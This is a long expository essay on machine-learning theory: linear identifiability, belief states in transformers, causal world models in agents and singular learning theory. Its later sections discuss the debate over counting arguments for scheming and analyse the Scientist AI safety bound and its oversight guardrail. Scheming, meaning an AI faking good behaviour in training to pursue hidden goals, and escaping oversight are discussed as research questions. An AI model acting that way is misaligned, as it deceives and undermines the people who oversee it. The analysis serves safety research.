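In most language models and many image classifiers, the network turns the input x into a vector f(x), the embedding, and has a vector g(y), the unembedding, for each possible output y. The dot products f(x)·g(y) are the logits, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)).

Suppose two such models have embeddings with m entries each and return the same probabilities for every input. If the vectors are varied enough, a single invertible matrix A relates the embeddings, with f(x) = A f′(x) for every x. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) contains an early proof of this property, called linear identifiability.

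The requirement of variety is known as the diversity condition. The embeddings must span all m dimensions, and so must the differences between the unembedding of a reference output y₀ and those of the other outputs. The differences can span m dimensions only if there are more than m possible outputs, which is true of language models. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 tokens, far more than the number of entries in its embeddings.

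The proof is short. Subtracting the log-probability of y₀ from that of y removes the normalising constant:

log( p(y|x) / p(y₀|x) ) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

The left side depends only on the output probabilities, so it is the same for both models. If we choose m outputs whose differences span the space, those differences form the columns of an invertible matrix L. The same outputs give a matrix L′ for the second model. The m equations combine into Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x). The matrix multiplying f′(x) is A, which must be invertible because otherwise the first model's embeddings could not span m dimensions.

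For example, suppose two optimal predictors give three outputs probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for some input. Relative to the third output, the log-ratios are log 7 = 1.946 and log 2 = 0.693. If the first model's unembedding differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1), its embedding must be (1.946, 0.693). If the second model's are (2, 0) and (1, 1), its embedding must be (0.973, −0.280). For every input, halving the first entry and subtracting the result from the second converts the first model's embedding into the second model's.

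A network with only two outputs has a single unembedding difference, which cannot span two dimensions. The probabilities then fix a two-entry embedding in one direction and leave it free in the other. Networks A and B in the previous section had this kind of freedom, since each had two hidden activations and one output.

When a linear map relates two models' embeddings, if a weighted sum of one model's embedding entries tracks the sentiment of a text, some weighted sum of the other's does too. Distances and angles between embeddings can differ between the two models.

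The theorem applies to any architecture with any number of layers before the embedding, so it does not restrict those layers. Agreement between two models also does not show that either has recovered the real factors behind the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) treats that as a separate question.

### When the outputs are only close

Trained networks' outputs never match exactly, so it matters whether nearly equal outputs imply nearly equivalent embeddings. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) rearranged the labels to prove that a small KL divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee nearly equivalent embeddings.

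Suppose a classifier has four labels, cat, dog, truck and ship, whose unembeddings point right, up, left and down and all have length 10. Each picture's embedding has length 1 and points the same way as its label's unembedding. A second classifier is the same except that dog and truck have swapped directions. For a picture of a cat, both give "cat" a probability of 0.9999, but the first gives "dog" 0.000045 and the second gives it 0.000000002. The KL divergence between the two classifiers is 0.00045 nats for every picture. Doubling the length of the unembeddings to 20 reduces the divergence to 0.00000004 nats without changing either classifier's embeddings.

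No linear map turns one model's embeddings into the other's. A linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, but cat's vector is opposite to truck's in the first model and to dog's in the second.

This is compatible with the linear identifiability theorem because its proof uses log-probabilities. For the picture of a cat, the log-probability of "dog" is about −10 in one model and −20 in the other. KL divergence multiplies this large gap by the tiny probability of "dog", so the gap adds little to it. Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of models like this with increasingly long unembeddings. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of vectors are linearly related, never rose above 0.001. So if each input has only one correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to the minimum cross-entropy while their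 embeddings are far from linearly related.

They also looked for this pattern in classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The classifiers used embeddings with only two entries. Photographs from the same category formed a cluster, and trucks and automobiles were neighbours in every run. But in one run the trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another they lay between automobiles and horses. These two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. The pair shows that clusters trade places in practice at nearly equal loss. However, it is not an example of nearly equal outputs, because the KL divergence between the models' outputs was large, at about 1.1 nats.

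Nielsen and colleagues defined a stricter distance between output distributions to get a guarantee. It rescales the log-probabilities of two models, measures how much the difference between them varies across inputs and across labels, and takes the largest value. An unlikely label therefore counts as much as a likely one. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2mε, where m is the number of entries in the embedding. With 1,000 entries, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.0005. The CIFAR-10 models were not close enough for it to apply. On a small artificial task, wider networks were closer to one another by this measure and had more similar representations.

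*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler distance, the typical size of the difference between two models' logits after shifting each model's logits to sum to zero. In the four-label example, the logit distance is 14 when the unembeddings have length 10 and 28 when they have length 20, so it grows while the KL divergence shrinks. A small logit distance does imply that the embeddings are nearly linearly related.

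KL divergence limits the logit distance only if no output probability falls below some floor τ. In that case,

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the floor can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.001 nats would then allow a squared logit distance of 23,000, so the bound barely restricts the logits.

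The 2026 paper also tests what this means for distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. The teacher classified pictures of birds, and a linear readout of its embeddings could also identify attributes such as crest colour. Students trained to minimise KL divergence classified the birds at least as well as the teacher, but a linear readout of their embeddings identified attributes only slightly more often than chance. Other students were trained to match the teacher's logits, and the better of two versions came within 17 percentage points of the teacher at identifying attributes. Part of the difference between the two kinds of student may come from how well each loss trains, because the students that matched logits were also closer to the teacher in KL divergence.

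### What a forecaster has to keep track of

Linear identifiability does not reach the earlier layers, but the task itself puts a requirement on them. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, with even odds between the two, and a network must forecast each flip from the flips so far. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 coin by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. If d is the number of heads minus the number of tails, the odds are 9^d to 1, and the best forecast is

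P(next flip is heads) = 0.1 + 0.8 × 9^d / (1 + 9^d)

The forecast probability of heads is 0.5 at the start, 0.82 after one head and 0.89 after two. It depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, so it is also 0.82 after head, tail, head.

Since each value of d gives a different forecast, anyone who sees an optimal network's output can work out d. The information must therefore be present in the network, but there are several ways to compute it:

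- add 1 for each head and subtract 1 for each tail;
- count heads and tails separately and subtract at the end;
- store the probability that the coin is the 0.9 one, and update it by Bayes' rule after each flip;
- multiply the number of flips by the share of heads minus the share of tails.

These methods leave different numbers inside the network. After one, two and three heads, a running difference is 1, 2 and 3, while the probability of the 0.9 coin is 0.9, 0.988 and 0.999. Neither sequence is a linear function of the other. But if the network ends in a softmax with a one-entry embedding, linear identifiability implies that the number in that embedding must be a fixed multiple of the log-odds of heads on the next flip, whichever method the network used. Those log-odds are 1.52 after one head and 2.09 after two.

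Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of the study of prediction in chaotic systems, generalises this idea. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probability to every possible future. For the coin, there is one causal state for each value of d. Any memory that allows optimal forecasts of the whole future must distinguish all the causal states, because two pasts that left the same memory would lead to the same forecasts, and pasts from different causal states require different ones. The memory may also hold more than the causal state, such as the order of the flips.

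A network can predict the next token optimally without distinguishing every causal state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) includes an example process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. Suppose an observer starts at an unknown point in the pattern. If the first two symbols are 0 and 1, the next one must be the random bit, and a 0 must follow it. If the first two symbols are 1 and 0, the observer could be at either of two points in the pattern. The next symbol is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 0 with probability only 0.25. The two pasts therefore give the same forecast for the next symbol but belong to different causal states.

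Whether a network must distinguish such pasts internally depends on its architecture. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and cannot reread earlier ones, so it must store the distinction as soon as it arises. A transformer can access every earlier symbol, so in principle it need not compute the distinction until it affects a forecast.

### Belief states in transformers

Shai and colleagues tested what transformers actually store. They generated training data with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer who knows the model but cannot see its state can keep a probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities, η, is the belief state, and it determines the probability of every future. When a token arrives, the observer updates it as follows:

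new η = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT)

where T contains, for each pair of hidden states, the probability of moving from the first to the second while emitting that token.

In Shai and colleagues' first experiment, the process had three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. The belief states that can occur form a fractal. They trained a transformer on the tokens alone and recorded its residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to. A linear map from the 64 entries of the final residual stream to the triangle reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training and also appeared on data that they had not used to fit the map. It vanished when they shuffled the belief states between inputs.

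But for this process, the belief state is a linear function of the next-token probabilities, so any good predictor might show the same picture. The second experiment avoids this problem by using a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token forecast. The activations of all layers together showed all 36, but the final layer alone did not. Distances between the transformer's representations followed distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-token forecasts much less closely (R² = 0.31). The transformer therefore stored distinctions that weren't necessary for predicting the next token.

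Later work examined how networks carry out the update and which form the beliefs take. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) presents a theory of how attention modifies the ideal update. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies data from two random processes that each respond to the other's output. An observer could keep one probability for every combination of hidden states, or a separate belief about each process. Both versions contain the same information if the two beliefs start out independent. If each process has three states and one process has two possible outputs, the combined version needs 17 dimensions and the separate version 7. In the paper's main experiment, linear maps recovered the separate beliefs from the trained transformer with R² of at least 0.992.

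These transformers were trained only on artificial data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight language models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models. The language models had to infer the process from the prompt. Across 40 processes, linear maps recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

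Those figures probably overstate how much of the belief state the models compute. For most types of process, R² was also fairly high on control sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before it. The main model's forecasts were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. But on most processes, the belief state was easier to recover from the activations than from the correct next-letter probabilities, by roughly the margin that theory predicts.

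Evidence from ordinary text is much weaker, because nobody knows the true hidden states. Levinson searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that behave like a mixture of three or more states (*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Of 13 candidate groups, 5 predicted the next token better as a mixture than through their best single feature, while none of three random control groups did. Only one of the five also scored well when used to steer the model's text, and its score of 0.42 was not far above the best control's 0.36. That group seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes curved surfaces, rather than flat triangles, in language models' activations that correspond to beliefs about a mean and a spread.

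### Agents that adapt to change

A predictor can be optimal on one fixed distribution without representing causes. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a symptom is present in 90% of those with the disease and 10% of those without it. The best prediction for a patient without the symptom is a 10% chance of disease, whether the disease causes the symptom or the symptom causes the disease. Now suppose a drug suppresses the symptom in everyone. If the disease causes the symptom, a patient without it has a 50% chance of disease, because the absence of the symptom is now uninformative. If the symptom causes the disease, the chance is still 10%. To predict correctly after the change, a predictor needs the direction of causation, which it cannot learn from the original data.

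Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, turned this observation into a theorem. Consider an agent that makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and on variables in its environment. If the agent decides optimally after every change in a large family, its decisions determine the causal graph of all the variables that affect the payoff, together with their probabilities. The main assumptions are:

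- The decision does not affect the environment variables that determine the payoff. Prediction and classification satisfy this, but most control tasks do not.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The agent copes with every local change to every variable, including variables it cannot observe, and with every random mixture of such changes. A local change replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone, for example by fixing it or reversing it.
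- The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so the theorem also covers agents that have to work it out.

The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require finely tuned probabilities, such as those that make a variable affect the spread of the payoff but never its average.

The proof extracts probabilities from the points where the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent bets on whether a patient has a complication, and the true probability is 0.8. If someone prevents the complication with probability q, the true probability falls to 0.8(1 − q), and an optimal agent switches its bet when this reaches 0.5, at q = 0.375. An observer who sees the switch can calculate the original probability as 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8. If giving every patient an infection moves the switch to q = 0.444, the original probability has risen to 0.9, so infection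 must be a cause of the complication. Richens and Everitt's algorithm combines many such measurements to reconstruct the whole graph.

Nearly optimal agents still determine an approximate causal model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall from optimal when this is small, and the model may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after any of these changes. But the range of changes is very wide, and no trained system is likely to handle all of them. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer changes to encode part of the causal model.

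Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents whose actions do affect the environment. Here the agent stays in one environment but has to pursue many goals, each of which may require up to n steps to be completed in order. The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its probabilities must not change over time. Suppose the agent's chance of success on every such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine the probability P of each transition between states, with an error of at most

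√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.03 when n is 501. The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and uses its first action to infer which goal is more likely to succeed. In a test environment with 20 states, the method worked even for agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

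No such guarantee is possible if the agent's goals concern only the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an optimal short-sighted agent may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The agent only has to pick the most promising action, whereas a predictor trained with cross-entropy has to output the probabilities themselves.

### Information that is present and information that is used

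The theorems on agents show that information is present in the sense that someone could calculate it from the agent's decisions. They hold for any architecture, so they would also apply to an enormous table that lists the right decision for every situation. Someone could calculate a causal model from such a table, but looking up a decision in it doesn't involve using that model. Richens and colleagues also note that their result does not show that an agent uses the model to plan.

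A hidden layer can also contain information in a form that later layers cannot easily use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) measures usable information for a given class of readouts by how much the best readout in the class lowers the cross-entropy. In the two-bit task from the first section, a hidden layer that simply stores a and b contains 0.368 nats of information about the label (0.693 − 0.325). A linear readout can use none of it, since logistic regression fails on this task.

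A linear readout can recover information that has no effect on the output. In network B from the previous section, one hidden activation is 5z, so a linear readout recovers z perfectly, but z cancels out of the output. Network A produces the same outputs without storing z, so optimal prediction does not require storing z.

Researchers test whether a network uses a belief state by changing that state and observing the output. Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief about one process with the value from a different sequence. This moved the forecasts about 98% of the way to the correct ones for the inserted belief, although the method failed for some other processes. Balcells and colleagues obtained similar shifts in large language models, mainly when they intervened in the last third of the layers. Inserting an unrelated belief did not produce these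 shifts.

Next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, so replacing the belief also replaces the forecast it implies. The new forecast alone could have produced the shift in these experiments. Balcells and colleagues therefore also changed beliefs in ways that left the next-token probabilities the same. The change carried through to later layers, but they could not establish whether it affected predictions beyond the next token.

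## Which of the equally good mechanisms does training produce?

When several mechanisms reach the same loss, which one training produces depends on the starting weights, the architecture, the optimiser, any penalty on large weights, and the order of the training examples. Together these make up the network's inductive bias, which is whatever makes training favour one solution over another with equal loss. In the modular addition experiments of Zhong and colleagues, for example, the type of attention largely determined whether a network learned the Clock or the Pizza mechanism.

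The network for y = 2x, whose output is w₂w₁x, is small enough to show several of these influences exactly. Suppose gradient descent minimises half the squared error. For each step, let a be the step size times x² times the gap between 2 and the current product. The step adds a·w₂ to w₁ and a·w₁ to w₂, so

new (w₁² − w₂²) = (1 − a²) × old (w₁² − w₂²)

If the steps are tiny, a² is negligible and the difference of squares keeps its starting value. Training from (0.1, 0.1) therefore ends at (√2, √2), while training from (2, 0) ends at about (2.20, 0.91). Larger steps shrink the difference, so with a step size of 0.1 and x = 1, training from (2, 0) ends at about (2.15, 0.93).

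The order of the examples matters too. With data x = 1 and x = 2 and a step size of 0.05, one pass from (2, 0) gives a difference of squares of 3.55 if x = 1 comes first and 3.36 if x = 2 comes first. A small penalty on large weights would pull all these runs towards (√2, √2), the smallest optimal pair.

These solutions differ only by a rescaling. In larger networks, the same influences can determine which representations or algorithms training produces, and no comparably simple formula predicts the result.

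### Volume near a solution

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes the solutions that an idealised learner would favour. The learner starts with a prior over weight settings and updates it by Bayes' rule. After n examples, the posterior probability density at a setting w is proportional to

(prior at w) × exp(−n × average loss at w)

This is a posterior over weights, whereas Scientist AI's Predictor aims at a posterior over statements about the world.

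Two weight settings that produce the same outputs have the same loss on every dataset, so the exponential factor in the posterior is the same for both. But weights are continuous, so the posterior assigns probability to regions rather than single points, and one solution may have more low-loss settings around it than another.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its output is wrong by w²(1 − w). Its excess loss, the amount above the minimum, is the square of that error. The output is correct at w = 0 and w = 1. Near w = 1, the error grows in proportion to the distance from 1, but near w = 0 it grows with the square of the distance from 0. The excess loss therefore stays below one in a million over a range about 0.002 wide around w = 1 and about 0.063 wide around w = 0.

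The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly this range shrinks as the permitted excess loss falls. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it through V(ε), the volume of weight settings with an excess loss below ε:

λ = limit of ε × (d/dε) log V(ε) as ε → 0

If V(ε) is proportional to a power of ε, the formula gives the exponent. In the example, the coefficient is 1/2 at w = 1 and 1/4 at w = 0. A lower coefficient means more volume remains as ε gets small.

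If some combinations of weights can change without affecting the loss, and the loss rises quadratically in every other direction, λ is half the number of those other directions. For example, a network with ten weights and four free directions has a λ of 3. A regular model has a unique best setting and a loss that curves upwards in every direction, so its λ is half the number of weights. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, explains that models with layers or hidden variables are generally not regular, and that their λ can be lower.

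Every optimal pair in the network for y = 2x has the same coefficient, 1/2, because one direction is free. The strip of low-loss settings is about five times as wide at (√2, √2) as at (10, 0.2), but both widths shrink at the same rate. So the coefficient does not distinguish the two solutions, and more data would not increase the fivefold difference.

### From volume to posterior weight

The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its total posterior weight before normalisation. For large n, Watanabe's formula gives it as

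free energy ≈ n × loss + λ log n

where the loss is that of the best setting in the region. A region's posterior weight is proportional to exp(−free energy), so if two solutions have the same loss, the ratio of their weights is n raised to the difference between their coefficients.

Suppose the coefficients are 5 and 6 and there are a million examples. Since log n is 13.8, the free energies differ by 13.8, and the solution with the lower coefficient gets e^13.8, or about a million, times the posterior weight of the other. This ratio is correct only up to factors that the formula leaves out, some of which are constant and others of which grow with powers of log n.

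In the one-weight example with a uniform prior, the posterior probability near w = 0 is about 32 times that near w = 1 after a million examples, and about 100 times after a hundred million.

The learner may also favour a slightly wrong solution for a long time. Suppose one solution has an excess loss of 0.001 nats and a coefficient of 5, while another has no excess loss and a coefficient of 20. The first has the lower free energy until n reaches about 180,000, when 0.001n exceeds 15 log n and the posterior moves to the second. Watanabe calls such jumps phase transitions and warns that they make it hard to tell whether learning is going wrong.

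A low coefficient also improves prediction. If the model can express the true distribution, a Bayesian learner that averages its predictions over the posterior has an expected excess loss of about λ/n. This holds for new examples from the training distribution but isn't guaranteed for other inputs.

The choice of prior can remove the preference for low coefficients. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice that does not depend on how the model is parameterized, has zero density at singular points such as w = 0 in the one-weight example. Watanabe notes that with this prior the coefficient of a singular model is at least half the number of weights. The two solutions in the example then get equal posterior weight.

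### Programs with the same output

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) applies this theory to Turing machines, which are simple models of computers. A Turing machine reads one symbol at a time from a tape. For each combination of symbol and internal state, a table of rules specifies what to write, which state to enter and which way to move.

Rule tables are discrete, so they have no volume around them. Murfet and Troiani create such a volume by having a second machine run the program from its table and misread each entry with some probability. The misreading probabilities are continuous parameters, and an ordinary program is the point where all of them are zero. The loss near that point depends on which misreadings change the output.

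In a simplified case, the second machine can misread three entries, with small probabilities w₁, w₂ and w₃, and the excess loss is proportional to the square of the chance of a wrong output. Three programs that agree when there are no misreadings can then have different coefficients:

| Program | Chance of a wrong output | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Needs all three entries | about w₁ + w₂ + w₃ | 3/2 |
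| Takes a majority vote of three copies | about w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃ | 3/4 |
| Needs only the first entry | w₁ | 1/2 |

After a million examples, the majority-vote program has about 30,000 times the posterior weight of the program that needs all three entries, up to constants. The program that ignores two entries has about 30 times the weight of the majority-vote program. Redundant copies raise a program's weight, but unused entries raise it more in this case.

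Murfet and Troiani prove a general bound for programs that correct errors. If a program still gives the right output after any C misreadings, and d kinds of misreading are possible, its coefficient is at most d / (2(C + 1)). For the majority vote, d is 3 and C is 1, which gives 3/4. The bound covers only the kinds of misreading the researcher allows. If every entry can go wrong, an error in the last step may change the output, and no later step can correct it.

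The main example is a program that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. It runs for two steps on the six strings of length one or two. Of the 30 possible ways to misread a single entry, 24 never change the output on their own. The loss curves upwards, to second order, in only four of the 30 directions. One of the four corresponds to the rule that keeps the machine in its accepting state when it reads an A. Misreading that rule can make the answer wrong for all three strings that begin with A.

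These results connect a program's internal structure to its posterior weight, a link you can't find by comparing outputs alone. But Murfet and Troiani do not calculate full coefficients for two competing programs. They compare the string-checking program with one found by automated search, but only for one misreading, where the loss has the same curvature for both.

The geometry also depends on the machine that runs the program. If the machine recognised part of the program and looked up that part's result in a table, misreadings of that part would have no effect, and its structure would not influence the learning coefficient. A program therefore has a learning coefficient only relative to a way of running it and a model of how errors occur.

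### From the ideal learner to gradient descent

Each run of gradient descent follows a path from its starting weights rather than sampling from the posterior, so it may never reach the region with the most posterior probability. With tiny steps from (2, 0), the network for y = 2x always ends at (2.20, 0.91), however much posterior probability lies elsewhere. Random variation between batches can make training explore more widely, but it does not necessarily reach regions in proportion to their posterior probability.

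Bushnaq and colleagues point out further problems in applying the theory to real networks. The theory defines the coefficient at a minimum of the loss, but training often stops before reaching one. When the loss is above its lowest possible value, nearby settings can also have equal loss while computing different functions, because they make different mistakes. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose measuring volume with a "behavioral loss", the average squared difference between a changed network's outputs and the original's.

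The limit in the definition creates another difficulty. Suppose the excess loss is c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.01. The first term dominates when the excess loss is well below 10⁻⁸, and the coefficient is 1/2. At losses well above 10⁻⁸, the second term dominates and the volume changes as if the coefficient were 1/4. After a million examples, most of the posterior lies at excess losses of around 10⁻⁶, so 1/4 is the more useful number. Bushnaq and colleagues propose measuring the coefficient at a chosen loss scale instead of taking the limit, but they have no general rule for choosing the scale.

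They also identify structures inside a network that create free directions, such as activations in a layer that depend linearly on one another and ReLU units that switch on for exactly the same training inputs. They argue informally that modular networks should have more free directions, in which case a bias towards low coefficients would favour modular mechanisms.

Even a learner that sampled the posterior perfectly could still find an unsafe mechanism. Free energy depends on the loss and the volume of nearby settings. A mechanism that would behave badly on unfamiliar inputs can have a low loss and a large volume, and the formula would not penalize it.

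### The dispute over counting arguments

People arguing about AI risk sometimes count possible outcomes without measuring their volumes. One argument of this kind is about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticises a version from a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. As Belrose and Pope summarise it, a schemer could have any of a wide variety of goals, since good behaviour in training could serve almost all of them, while a non-schemer must have benign goals. There are therefore more possible schemers, so training seems more likely to produce one.

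Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, neural networks could not generalise. Suppose a network must learn to tell whether the first of ten bits is 1, and is trained on half of the 1,024 possible inputs. About 10^154 functions fit the training data perfectly. If each were equally likely, the chance of getting at least 90% of the remaining inputs right would be below 10⁻⁸⁰. But ordinary networks learn such a rule easily, so counting functions is a very poor guide to what training produces.

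This is a strong objection to a strict counting argument, which treats all goals as equally likely. Some people who take scheming seriously accept that the strict version is weak. In a looser version, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight simply because many goals could lead to it, unless there is a specific reason to expect training to avoid it. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* states the general argument with a similar condition, that the larger group is more likely "absent any strong reason" to expect the smaller one.

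Defenders of the looser version also dispute the comparison with generalisation. Researchers spent years finding architectures and training methods that generalise well, and their success doesn't show that it was unreasonable to worry about overfitting (fitting the training data without learning the general rule). On this view, researchers still lack the corresponding methods for preventing scheming. This is a reason for caution, but not for thinking that scheming is likely, because it doesn't show that training favours schemers.

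Learning coefficients show why counting possible goals is a poor way to predict which one training produces. After a million examples, one solution with a coefficient of 5 has about as much posterior probability as a million solutions with a coefficient of 6 combined, up to constants. Estimating the chance of scheming this way would require the volumes of weights that lead to schemers and to benign systems, and an account of how gradient descent differs from sampling. Those volumes can't be inferred from the number of possible goals or from networks' success on ordinary tasks.

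### The Scientist AI bound

In their safety case for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues use a counting argument in the opposite direction to argue that dangerous Predictors are rare. They first fix a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail, separate code that uses the Predictor's own estimates, withholds any answer whose release appears to raise the log-odds of H by at least a set amount.

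A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a threshold, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. The exact posterior determines this increase, regardless of what the Predictor estimates. For example, if H has a probability of 1 in 10,000 when the system never answers, and A_safe is 0.1, a Predictor that raises that probability above about 1.1 in 10,000 is dangerous.

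Bengio and colleagues then divide Predictors into loss bands, which are narrow ranges of the training objective J. Two numbers summarise the risk:

- R_shell is the highest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the weights are random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band.

The theorem is that, at every step of training,

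probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

For example, if R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

The proof adds up the risk from each band. Suppose training ends in one band 30% of the time and in another 70% of the time. Before training, the dangerous fractions are 10⁻⁹ and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and training multiplies them by 1,000 and 200, respectively. The total risk is 0.3 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.7 × 8 × 10⁻⁸, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. The bound is higher, at one in a million, because it multiplies the largest fraction by the largest multiplier.

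The theorem formally requires only that C_bad be finite, which is a weak condition. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, training can multiply that fraction by at most a billion, since no fraction can exceed 1. But if C_bad is a billion, the bound is 1, which holds for any probability. The bound is therefore useful only if C_bad and the fraction of dangerous Predictors are both small enough, which Bengio and colleagues argue but do not prove.

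### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot severely harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical turns for each user, or 10,000 in all. If each error had a probability of 0.01 and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

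Independence is a poor assumption for a neural network because the same weights produce all its answers. A single fault could make the network underestimate harm in all 10,000 cases. If one Predictor in a million within a band had such a fault and was dangerous as a result, R_shell would be at least one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues reply that widespread errors raise the loss, which moves a Predictor into a higher-loss band. This helps protect the low-loss bands, particularly because the design gives safety queries a minimum share of the total weight. But R_shell is the highest fraction across all bands, including those with high loss.

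An untrained Predictor that returns 0.5 for every query estimates the same probability of harm whether the system releases an answer or withholds it. A guardrail that withholds an answer only when releasing it raises the estimated probability of harm by some positive amount would therefore let every answer through. That may be harmless when the only answers are the Predictor's own uninformative ones, but not when the Predictor is used to screen a chatbot. High-loss bands could therefore make R_shell large even if dangerous Predictors are rare among well-trained ones.

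A more detailed bound in the same paper avoids this problem by treating each band separately and weighting it by the chance that training is in that band. Within a band, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most

exp(K + K_μ + log N − dΨ)

Here d is the number of independent ways in which Predictors in the band can vary, Ψ measures how quickly dangerous patterns become rare as d grows, and N is the number of these patterns. K_μ allows for the possibility that random initialisation makes the patterns more common than they are in a neutral reference distribution, and K allows for the possibility that training makes them more common still. Bengio and colleagues expect dΨ to be much larger than the other terms, because there are enormously many possible queries and harm depends on relatively few of them.

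The bound follows from its assumptions, but one of them is that dangerous patterns are this rare. The paper acknowledges that Ψ could collapse if the errors that matter for harm align with flat, high-volume directions of the loss landscape. This exception is important because, according to singular learning theory, a Bayesian learner puts most of its posterior probability on high-volume regions.

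### Does training make them more common?

Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, a property they call consequence-invariance. Roughly, if two Predictors differ only by a relabelling of equally likely futures, training must treat them the same way. The paper proves that the exact posterior has a matching symmetry, but it leaves to future work how to build a training process that meets this requirement.

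The symmetry also protects only partly against steering. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecasts affect the odds. A Predictor with the required left-right symmetry cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides, since it would have to steer it equally towards −5. It could still steer it towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

The lack of a direct reward also does not guarantee that C_bad is small. In the ten-bit task, training gives no signal about the inputs it leaves out, yet the network gets most of them right. Even if only half of all training runs did this, initialisation and training together would favour such functions by a factor of more than 10⁸⁰ over a uniform count. The factor is so large because networks are biased towards simple rules. A similar bias could make a dangerous pattern of errors common if the pattern were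 simple for the network to compute. A complicated plan that needed different errors in different situations would benefit less from this bias.

Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for this effect by comparing Predictors with similar loss to see whether properties that affect the optimiser, such as gradients or curvature, predict danger. Researchers could also search narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but the claim would remain unproven if they found none, because random sampling could easily miss dangerous Predictors that were only one in a billion. Low-loss bands are especially hard to sample, since randomly initialised networks almost never predict well.

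The safety case also depends on the exact posterior being safe. A Predictor that matched it perfectly could still be dangerous if the data contained too little information about a hazard, or if many individually acceptable answers combined to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues state the posterior's safety as a separate condition that developers must check or assume for each system.

Like J, the bound counts tables of answers, so two networks with the same table are either both dangerous or both safe. The mechanism still affects the bound's two numbers, because it influences which errors occur together and how often initialisation and training produce each table. Estimating either number therefore requires assumptions about how networks compute their answers, even though mechanisms appear in neither definition.

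## What do equally optimal networks do on inputs that training rarely or never showed?

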